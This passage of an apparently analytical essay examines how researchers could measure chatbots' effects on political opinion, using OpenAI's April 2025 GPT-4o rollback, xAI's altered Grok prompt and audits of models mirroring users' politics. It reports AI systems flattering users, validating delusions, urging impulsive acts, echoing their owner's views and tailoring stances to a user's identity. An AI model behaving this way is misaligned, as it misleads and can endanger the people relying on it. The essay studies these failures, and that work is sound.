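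The Change.org study reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its estimates combine the effects of OpenAI's training, Change.org's prompt and a home page that encouraged people to use the tool. Change.org tried different prompts during the test months, and the estimated effects on style spiked then, which suggests the wording of the prompt mattered. Corpus and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the prompts because they didn't know which users had received which version.

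Researchers could apply the same methods to a single rule if a developer introduced it in some countries first. But rules about political content often differ between countries because the countries' politics differ. For example, Google imposed early limits on what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India because those elections were approaching. An election campaign can change opinions on its own, so a comparison with countries that had no election would violate the parallel trends assumption, even if researchers knew exactly when the limits began and what they covered.

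## What developers' own tests and reversals can show

A developer can learn what a new rule does by giving it to randomly chosen users and leaving others in the same countries on the old one. Companies call this an A/B test. Suppose the chatbot in the invented case has 500 million users a week. Its developer could keep five million people on the actual rule and move another five million to the equal-space rule, involving only 2 percent of its users. An election or a wave of layoffs would affect both groups equally, and the developer would know who had used which version. These tests come closer than any other kind of study to isolating the effect of one value choice in ordinary use, but they usually measure how much people like a chatbot rather than what they believe.

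### What an A/B test records

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests new models for ChatGPT. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations and safety checks, and expert staff do a "vibe check" by spending time talking with the model. It then gives the new version to a small number of users and tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers they prefer, and how they use the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that daily and weekly return rates became the company's key measures of success.

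A thumbs-up for a summary of basic income could come from someone who learned something or from someone who already agreed with it. Companies still rely on such signals because they are easy to collect. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals* describes this trade-off at Slingshot AI, whose chatbot Ash offers mental health support. The 2026 paper explains that a standard depression questionnaire is hard to use at scale because it burdens users and many drop out, whereas the system logs return visits automatically.

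Ratings can also favour a version that is worse for its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic models harmed people's judgement, yet people clearly preferred a model that validated them. In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Given a choice of which to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

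A developer could add a question about beliefs. If 1 percent of each group in the invented test answered one question about basic income, the developer would have 50,000 answers per group and a margin of error of about 0.6 points. But the rule might also change who answers. Suppose support is really 40 percent in both groups. Under the equal-space rule, supporters and opponents answer at the same rate of 1 percent. Under the actual rule, the chatbot's slant annoys some opponents, and only 0.8 percent of them answer. Support among those who answer is then

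(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 45 percent.

The developer would find a five-point effect that doesn't exist, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. To avoid this, the developer would have to recruit people before assigning them to a version and then follow up with as many of them as possible.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o because its test results were favourable, then withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By OpenAI's account, the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

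The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new post-training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned more specifically that the version was too sycophantic, and management approved it because its users came back more often.

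The episode is an awkward example of a value choice, because OpenAI had not chosen flattery as a value. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But the company had chosen to reward the model for pleasing users and to give the test results more weight than its testers' doubts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

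### Why the update gives no estimate of belief change

In its account, OpenAI does not mention measuring what users believed before the update. This matters even more for flattery than for an ordinary slant, because a flattering chatbot encourages both supporters and opponents of, for example, a basic income, and their opposite shifts can cancel out in the average. A researcher would need to know each person's earlier views to detect those shifts.

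There was also almost no comparison group. The small A/B test had a control group but recorded the wrong outcomes, and the rollout was complete by 25 April. OpenAI could compare people who got the update on Thursday with people who got it on Friday, but their exposure differed by only about a day. If a chatbot shifts its users by 0.01 SD a week, as in the earlier toy calculation, an extra day would add about 0.0014 SD. A researcher would need about 7.7 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

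A holdout, a randomly chosen group kept on the old version, would have provided a better comparison. But the update lasted only about four days, so even with a holdout, a researcher would need about 480,000 people in each group to detect the shift. In the toy calculation, the shift would reach 0.19 SD after a year, and a holdout kept that long would need only about 450 people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run a short test on a very large sample, but keeping a modest holdout for longer is far more effective.

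These calculations concern average opinion, but sycophancy could severely affect a few people and barely affect everyone else. According to The Decoder, the New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are more direct evidence about beliefs than any A/B test, because some of these people had developed delusions that the chatbot validated. But not all of them used the April version, and a list of cases doesn't show how many would have had a crisis anyway.

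Even a perfect measure of belief change would have captured the effect of the whole update. Suppose, with invented figures, that only two of the changes matter:

| Version | Answers that flatter the user |
|---|---|
| Old version | 10% |
| With the ratings reward only | 12% |
| With the memory change only | 11% |
| With both | 30% |

The two changes look harmless when tested separately, and adding their effects predicts 13 percent flattery instead of 30. Removing the ratings reward from the final version would cut flattery by 19 points, and removing the memory change would cut it by 18, so the separate shares add up to more than the whole 20-point rise, as with attributable fractions. A developer has to test the combinations too to find such interactions, and three changes already make eight versions. OpenAI says it tested many adjustments independently before combining them. The rollback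 couldn't reveal the cause either, because it undid every change at once.

### What outsiders can learn from release dates

Researchers without access to a company's data can look for changes in users around the date of an update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using the chatbot for mental health support or becoming emotionally attached to it began to rise almost immediately after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A study comparing users before and after the flattering update of April 2025 would therefore have had as its baseline a version that may already have been changing how people used ChatGPT.

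The evidence suggests that GPT-4o caused the rise but doesn't prove it. The statistical model allowed trends to change direction only at the dates of twelve major releases, so a change that began between two releases would appear to start at one of them. GPT-4o's release also gave more people free access to a newer model, which could have changed who was posting. Dai and colleagues measured what users thought worth posting about, which can change even if their habits don't.

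*The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses model updates to study ideas instead of emotions. It tests whether the variety of concepts in ChatGPT conversations fell faster after new GPT versions than the passage of time would predict, using the most active 1 percent of users in its dataset. All six versions of the analysis estimated a faster fall, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Following the same people over time makes it less likely that a change in who uses ChatGPT explains the results. The analysis doesn't show which part of an update was responsible, or whether people who wrote about fewer concepts had fewer in mind.

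Withdrawing a model can itself also affect people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, thousands of users protested, and the company made the old model available again. The Decoder reports on an analysis of 1,482 posts from the protest, in which users described grief much like that of losing a friend. Comparing users before and after such a change would therefore combine the effect of the new model's behaviour with the shock of losing the old one.

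### A changed line in Grok's prompt

xAI gave a much simpler cause for Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies lasted a few hours. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that it had reversed the change, which had circumvented its review process. CNBC Africa reports that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add further checks and monitor the chatbot's responses around the clock.

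The timing supports this explanation, since the model's training could hardly have changed and changed back within hours. Outside evidence about the instruction is weaker. SpaceDaily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the subject, but chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour can be false. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found that the prompts xAI published afterwards contained mainly technical instructions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI didn't make clear whether the same change had caused replies in which Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

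xAI said that the change violated its "core values", so the episode shows what one line of a prompt can do to a model without showing that the company had adopted the view in question. Something similar had happened in February. Users reading Grok's prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. The company still decides who can edit the prompt and who has to approve an edit.

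xAI's statement gave a cause and a list of remedies, but no figures on how many people had read the replies or what they made of them. Exposure was probably slight for most of those who asked Grok something. *Asking Grok* (2026) examines 169,137 exchanges on X and finds that 76.8 percent of users asked only one question, while 1.46 percent asked five or more. Grok's answers on X are public, however, so other people could read them too. Users who had asked about baseball were also likely to notice that something was wrong, and may have come to trust Grok less instead of believing the claim. Many more people may have heard the claim through news coverage of the malfunction. A survey that found a change in beliefs about South Africa that week couldn't have separated Grok's replies from the reports about them.

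A prompt may be only part of the cause of a chatbot's behavior. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, a data ethics lecturer, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", and that changes to the prompt had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from its training data. xAI later explained that when someone asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched the web for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that (quoted in Willison, 2025). By this account, a chatbot can adopt its owner's opinions without being told to. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

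### A proven change and an unknown effect

These episodes support two different conclusions about attribution. People who hold developers responsible for their chatbots' effects on public opinion can point out that, within days or hours, decisions inside two companies changed what their chatbots told people around the world. This settles the first step between a developer's rule and a country's average opinion, which is whether the rule changes what the chatbot says. It also answers part of the many-hands objection, because the companies themselves traced the behaviour to particular decisions.

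None of this shows a change in anyone's beliefs, but nobody measured beliefs in a way that could have detected one.

A researcher could try to fill the gap by combining the episodes with separate experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann estimated how instructing a model to be more sycophantic affects people's decisions, and the researcher could apply that estimate to ChatGPT's users. But the researcher would need to know how much more sycophantic the April version was than the one before it, measured on the experiment's scale. OpenAI described it as "noticeably more" sycophantic but gave no figure. The researcher would also have to assume that a few days of ordinary use have the same effect as ten decisions in a paid study.

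### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A better way to measure effects on people existed a month before the GPT-4o rollback. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined OpenAI's own data with a randomised trial. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for emotional language in more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them, and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

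The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Each participant received a ChatGPT account created for the trial and used it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, for $100. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The two voices ran on the same model but had different system prompts, so comparing them comes close to isolating a choice about the chatbot's personality. The researchers registered their questions in advance, obtained ethics board approval, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

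In ordinary use of the platform, most kinds of emotional language were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to a version, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. The difference in ordinary use probably arose because people looking for an emotional conversation chose voice.

The trial's results on wellbeing are less clear. The full report by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, first reported that people with either voice ended the trial less lonely than people with text, after controlling for time spent with the chatbot. But the assigned version affected that time, which ranged from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who spent six minutes a day with the chatbot was typical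 of the engaging voice group but would have been an unusually keen user in the text group, so comparing the two brings back differences between people that random assignment had removed.

According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Heavier users still had worse outcomes on average, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

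The null result can't rule out small effects. Each of the three versions had about 327 users, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations in a simple comparison, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for initial scores. More than 60 percent of those recruited didn't finish, and if dropout rates differed between versions, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

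The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. An independent study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, supplied that comparison by randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time with others, partly because they asked people instead of a chatbot for help. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI. The study measured the effect of using AI assistants at all, so it can't show the effect of any particular rule.

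Neither study measured political beliefs, but the OpenAI and MIT design would suit research that does. Researchers could replace the two voice prompts with the leaning rule and the equal-space rule, and the loneliness questions with questions about policy. A developer could study people on the product they already use, whereas Velez and colleagues had to build a platform and attract people to it for their experiment on basic income.

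### What companies choose to publish

Internet companies know how to measure long-run effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) draws on industry experience with long-run tests, including holdouts at Pinterest and a lengthy audio advertising experiment on the radio service Pandora. Chatbot developers have published other kinds of research in 2026. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that how people approached AI was generally more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. That association could arise because people who feel well use AI differently. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a randomised experiment, run with Bocconi University, that measured the quality and originality of work by more than 1,000 students. Neither study estimates the effect of a value choice on political beliefs.

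A company also decides which results to release. Suppose it runs five internal tests of a rule and finds shifts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in users' opinions. The average is 2 points, but if the company publishes only the two smallest results, readers will see an average of 0.5. Both published results could still be accurate. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many tests the company ran.

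The OpenAI and MIT study shows that companies don't always hide unwelcome results, since it reported worse outcomes among heavy users of OpenAI's own product. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the company was slow to act on the findings. Safety researchers took from the study the idea of reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months.

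Public explanations are biased towards changes that users notice. OpenAI and xAI explained their changes after users had complained about bizarre behaviour. A slight slant in a model's summaries of basic income might never lead to a complaint, a rollback or a statement, even if it lasted for years and had a larger total effect than a model that flattered users for four days. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users can't normally see changes to a system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) showed that outsiders can sometimes detect such changes from a model's answers alone, but they would still not know how the changes had affected anyone's beliefs.

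### Whether users have agreed

Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Developers run ordinary product tests with much weaker consent. Users of Ash agree separately to research on their anonymised conversations, but the developer assigns them to experiments under its general terms of service. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase for trying models before release.

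Applying the stricter standard only to research can make it harder for companies to check whether their products cause harm. A company that gives half of its users a more flattering model and counts their return visits is running a product test. If it also asks whether the model made them lonelier or changed their politics, it is doing research on people and may need their explicit consent. The users face the same risk either way, but the company could discover any harm only if it asks. Asking about politics raises a further problem, because the company would then hold a record of its users' opinions.

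Asking for consent also affects the results. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) warns that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. Participants who are told that a test concerns basic income may watch for a slant they would otherwise have missed. To avoid this, Velez and colleagues told people that they might see persuasive information but did not name the subject. A developer could do the same with volunteers and explain the details afterwards, though the result would apply most directly to users willing to volunteer.

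## Separating the chatbot from its users and from other media

In an A/B test, the developer decides which version each person gets. Outside such tests, people pick their own chatbot and may pick one that already suits their politics. This self-selection can create a large difference between two chatbots' users even if neither chatbot has changed anyone's mind.

In a hypothetical case, 70 percent of chatbot A's users and 40 percent of chatbot B's were conservative before they signed up. A survey a year later would find a 30-point gap even if neither chatbot had any effect. The gap would also carry over to opinions that depend on ideology. If 20 percent of conservatives and 60 percent of everyone else support a basic income, support is

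0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 percent among A's users, and

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44 percent among B's users.

A newspaper could easily report this 12-point gap as evidence that A turns people against a basic income.

### Who uses which chatbot

Republicans and Democrats in the United States are about equally likely to use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats use one, counting independents with the party they lean toward. Individual chatbots have more distinctive audiences. The table combines figures from the same survey published in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* and *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (both Pew Research Center, 2026).

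| Share who use it | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 19% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 11% | 29% | 20% |
| Copilot | 17% | 17% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 4% |

By these figures, men make up about half of ChatGPT's users, 69 percent of Claude's and 73 percent of Grok's. Adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those over 64 to use Claude, but only about three times as likely to use ChatGPT. Age and gender both predict political views, so the users of different chatbots would probably differ politically even if nobody chose a chatbot for its politics.

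Evidence on party is patchier. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, reports that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. The differences are much larger among election campaign staff. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes Claude as the Democrats' tool, ChatGPT as the Republicans', and Grok as almost exclusive to Republicans. Campaign staff care far more about politics than most people do, so their choices are a poor guide to the public's.

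He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, directly observed how people choose between chatbots with different political leanings. They built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1, and gave one left-leaning news sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. In one of their two experiments, 293 people saw examples of each chatbot's sources and chose which chatbot to use. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People therefore do select by ideology when they can see it, although more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot.

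People who choose one chatbot over another are also choosing what it will say, but only on topics where the two differ. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six models writing tasks on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text. Grok differed most, on topics such as migration, crime and gender. If Claude's and Gemini's users disagree about a policy on which the two models write much the same thing, self-selection is a more likely explanation than the models' influence. If Grok's users disagree with Claude's about migration, the cause could be self-selection, influence or both.

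### Switching for political reasons

People's choice of chatbot can also change suddenly. In late February 2026, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump had just called it a "Radical Left AI company", and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Claude then overtook ChatGPT as the top U.S. app, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Tech Newsday reported in *QuitGPT* (2026) that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295 percent in a day, while downloads of Claude rose 37 percent one day and 51 percent the next. In three surveys in March and April, Epoch AI estimated that 3.0, then 4.4, then 4.3 percent of American adults had used Claude in the past week.

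None of these figures shows the politics of the people who switched. If they were mostly liberals, the average opinion of Claude's users moved left without Claude persuading anyone. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, half of whom support a basic income, and another 400,000 people, 80 percent of whom support it, switch from a rival chatbot. Support rises from 50 to 59 percent among the first chatbot's users and falls among the rival's, although nobody has changed their mind.

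Attitudes to AI in general are also shifting differently by party. In a poll reported by Axios (2026), 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. A comparison of chatbot users in two different years may therefore compare different mixes of people.

### Chatbots that adapt to the user

Users also influence the chatbot. The political scientist Joan Timoneda measured this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026). Scripted users, who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, held 7,500 conversations with six models and revealed that identity through their opinions on the topic. In the conversations about abortion, the user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also scored the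 answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without endorsing a view counted as taking no position. The main results held with either model's scores alone.

| Model | Answers that took no position | Average positions across user identities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
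| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Claude mainly varied how often it took a position, doing so in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of those to everyone else. Because every model agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, Timoneda concludes that restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability to adapt to users.

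Most models stopped adapting their answers to the user when the evidence was clear. On climate change, four of them gave sceptics and non-sceptics almost the same answers. On a scale where 10 stands for the scientific consensus, Grok averaged 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves but 6.8 with strong sceptics. It was also the only model whose answers about gun control varied with what the user had said about abortion.

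The GPT-5.5 result is the most reliable because the model nearly always took a position. Grok's abortion figures rest on only 122 answers, and nobody knows what it would have said in the other cases. When Timoneda filled in the missing answers with those least favourable to the finding, only GPT-5.5 still clearly mirrored users on abortion.

Timoneda also ran the same scripts on an older model, Grok 3, in February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strong liberals, depending on how often they had pressed it, and 0.8 with strong conservatives, so it still adapted to conservatives but no longer to liberals. An auditor who counted every refusal as a neutral 5 would have found averages of 5.1 and 4.7, and could have concluded that little had changed.

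This comparison is less reliable than the main audit, since the February conversations were not part of the registered plan and only one model scored them. It also doesn't show why Grok changed. xAI publicly explained the 2025 change to Grok's prompt, but a difference between releases could be deliberate or a side effect of other training. Nobody can repeat the February test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

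Real accounts contain years of conversations instead of a few scripted remarks. Researchers at Princeton University tested such accounts for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the midterms, 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with ChatGPT's memory of them on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

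These results are preliminary, and they may understate how much ChatGPT adapts, since a chatbot can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The slant can also spread to subjects the user has never raised. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) set up ChatGPT accounts with remembered views typical of Republicans or Democrats on topics such as abortion and guns, then asked about other issues. The Republican accounts got more answers about the "economy" and "local" matters, and the Democratic ones more about "democracy" and "global" matters. The study used one account for each set of remembered views, so some of the difference could be chance.

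### A treatment that depends on the person

Mirroring users' opinions can make an ineffective chatbot look persuasive. If supporters of a basic income get favourable answers and opponents get critical ones, each user's opinion will match the answers they received, even if the answers changed no one's mind. In that case, a researcher with perfect records of every conversation would find a strong correlation, but only because users' opinions shaped the chatbot's answers.

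Random assignment removes that error but leaves another problem. Experiments normally assume that everyone in the treated group gets the same treatment, as when every patient takes the same pill. With a mirroring chatbot, the user's earlier opinion determines the treatment. Suppose its answers raise supporters' enthusiasm by two points on a 100-point scale and lower opponents' by two. The average effect is

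2 × (share of supporters) − 2 × (share of opponents).

In a country where 70 percent support a basic income, the chatbot raises average support by 0.8 points. In a country where 40 percent support it, the same chatbot with the same rule lowers average support by 0.4 points. In an evenly divided country, the average doesn't change, but the gap between supporters and opponents grows by four points.

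A trial's result can therefore be correct for its participants but have the wrong sign for another population, so researchers have to report effects separately for people with different starting views. Attribution also becomes more complicated, because a developer that lets its chatbot mirror users may be responsible for driving them apart, but the direction each user moves depends on their own politics.

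Trials on newly created accounts will miss some personalization, because the chatbot has no information about the participants yet. In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues reduced the problem by letting people bring a file of preferences from their usual chatbot.

### What the chatbot replaces

People who start using a chatbot often use other online sources less. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studied desktop browsing in 2,041 American households that took up chatbots between December 2022 and December 2023. It compared early adopters with households that had not started yet. Use of traditional search engines was more than 20 percent lower from about 20 weeks after adoption. Visits to smaller websites, educational sites and the programming forum Stack Overflow also fell. Visits to Wikipedia, Reddit, social media and news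 sites did not change noticeably.

Most chatbots at that time couldn't look up current events, so they could hardly replace the news. Chatbots can now look them up, and by February 2026, 13 percent of American adults were getting news from one, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Chatbots may replace more news use now than when Padilla and colleagues collected their data, but we can't infer how much more from browsing in 2023.

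Suppose a chatbot's answers raise support for a basic income by two points, but the websites that users stopped visiting had been raising it by 1.5 points. Adopting the chatbot then raises support by only half a point. A researcher could try to isolate the two-point effect by comparing adopters and non-adopters who search the web equally often. But this would reintroduce self-selection if adopters who still search as much as before are unusually curious or distrustful.

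The problem is smaller when researchers study a single value choice. Two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how they describe a basic income probably replace about the same amount of searching, so comparing them mostly cancels out the effect of users seeing fewer other sources.

### Events that reach everyone

News can change opinions and send people to chatbots at the same time. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20 percent in states that held primaries in May 2026. If a campaign debate about a basic income leads more people to support the policy and more people to ask chatbots about it, a researcher will see support and chatbot use rise together, however the chatbots answer.

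*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots to get information about the election in the autumn. If an opinion shift appears equally among the other 92 percent, it probably has another cause, unless AI text reached them some other way.

### AI text without a chatbot

People who never use a chatbot can still be exposed to AI output in several ways. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while about half never use a chatbot. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, at least 11 percent of all adults must read them without using a chatbot. They make up more than a fifth of the non-users, who are supposedly unexposed.

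On X, people who never ask Grok anything can read its replies to others. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines 24,439 posts that users asked Grok to check. Grok rated 40 percent of them true, 38 percent false and 20 percent mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. Even incorrect verdicts could influence people. In the experiment by He and colleagues where participants chose their chatbot, an incorrect verdict on a true headline lowered their trust in the headline by about one point on a five-point scale.

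A model's value choices can also reach people through reference works. xAI's own model writes the articles in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia the company launched in October 2025. Triedman and Mantzarlis, in *What did Elon change?* (2025), found that Grokipedia's articles on American and British legislators cite a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's do.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. A language classifier estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals. In nine out of ten Republican biographies, the author seemed more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democratic biographies did not differ on average. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion law, while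 Grokipedia's sentence about the signing also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

Ideology seems to explain the shift more than party does. For politicians who had served in Congress, the apparent slant rose about twice as steeply with voting record on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, so the most liberal politicians' biographies moved left from Wikipedia to Grokipedia. Biographies of Republicans in races where Elon Musk's political fund had spent heavily showed no clear extra shift. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would, which would mean it mirrors the subject instead of the reader. But the classifier can't fully distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions in more detail.

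AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count that Koch and Posztos report. Someone who has never used Grok could therefore receive xAI's framing through another company's product. This makes it harder to compare chatbots with each other, or users with non-users.

Every obvious comparison group has a flaw. Non-users also read AI text, and they are much older on average than users. Users of a rival chatbot chose it themselves, and the rival may draw on the same sources. The same people a few years earlier were exposed to different news. Researchers have four main ways to reduce these problems.

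### Adjusting for earlier views

The simplest remedy is to compare similar users. In the hypothetical case, a researcher who compared A's conservative users with B's, and A's other users with B's, would correctly find no difference. Bloom and Makridis made a similar adjustment and found that a partisan gap in AI use disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation.

This adjustment works only if the researcher has accurately measured everything that affects both the choice of chatbot and the opinion. Suppose the survey puts 10 percent of people in the wrong ideological group. Support for a basic income then still differs between the two chatbots' users, by about 4 points among those recorded as conservative and about 5.5 points among the rest, even though neither chatbot has any effect. More than a third of the original 12-point gap remains after the adjustment.

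If the chatbot has already moved someone to the right, adjusting for their current ideology also removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so researchers can learn what they believed beforehand only from older surveys that happened to record it. Adjustment is most convincing when a gap is far too large for any plausible hidden difference to explain, and small persuasion effects don't meet that standard.

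### Following people who switch

A researcher can instead interview the same people repeatedly and see whether their opinions change when they move from one chatbot to another. This removes the effect of constant differences between people, such as upbringing or lifelong party loyalty, because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones.

The method assumes that nothing else changed the person's opinion at about the time of the switch. The rush from ChatGPT to Claude in February 2026 breaks that assumption, because the news that led people to switch could also have changed what they thought about the military, the president or AI companies. Someone whose views are already moving left may also switch for that reason, and a change that began earlier would then be attributed to the new chatbot. Several interviews before the switch can reveal such a trend, but not a sudden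 change of opinion in the same week as the switch.

Switches for non-political reasons, such as when an employer changes supplier to save money, are more useful. Even then, the new chatbot starts without the old one's memory, so the comparison is between a familiar chatbot that has adapted to the user and an unfamiliar one that hasn't, as well as between two companies' values.

### Encouraging a random group

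Researchers can't force people to use a chatbot for years, but they can make it more attractive to a random half of them, for instance with a free subscription. Suppose 60 percent of those who get the offer use the chatbot, compared with 50 percent of the rest, and support for a basic income is 0.4 points higher in the group with the offer. If the offer worked only by getting more people to use the chatbot, the effect on those people is

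0.4 / (0.60 − 0.50) = 4 points.

Velez and colleagues used the same calculation for their covert chatbot. Here it would give a wrong estimate if the offer also changed opinions by making people grateful to the company, or if it made some people less likely to use the chatbot. Self-selection and news events affect both groups equally.

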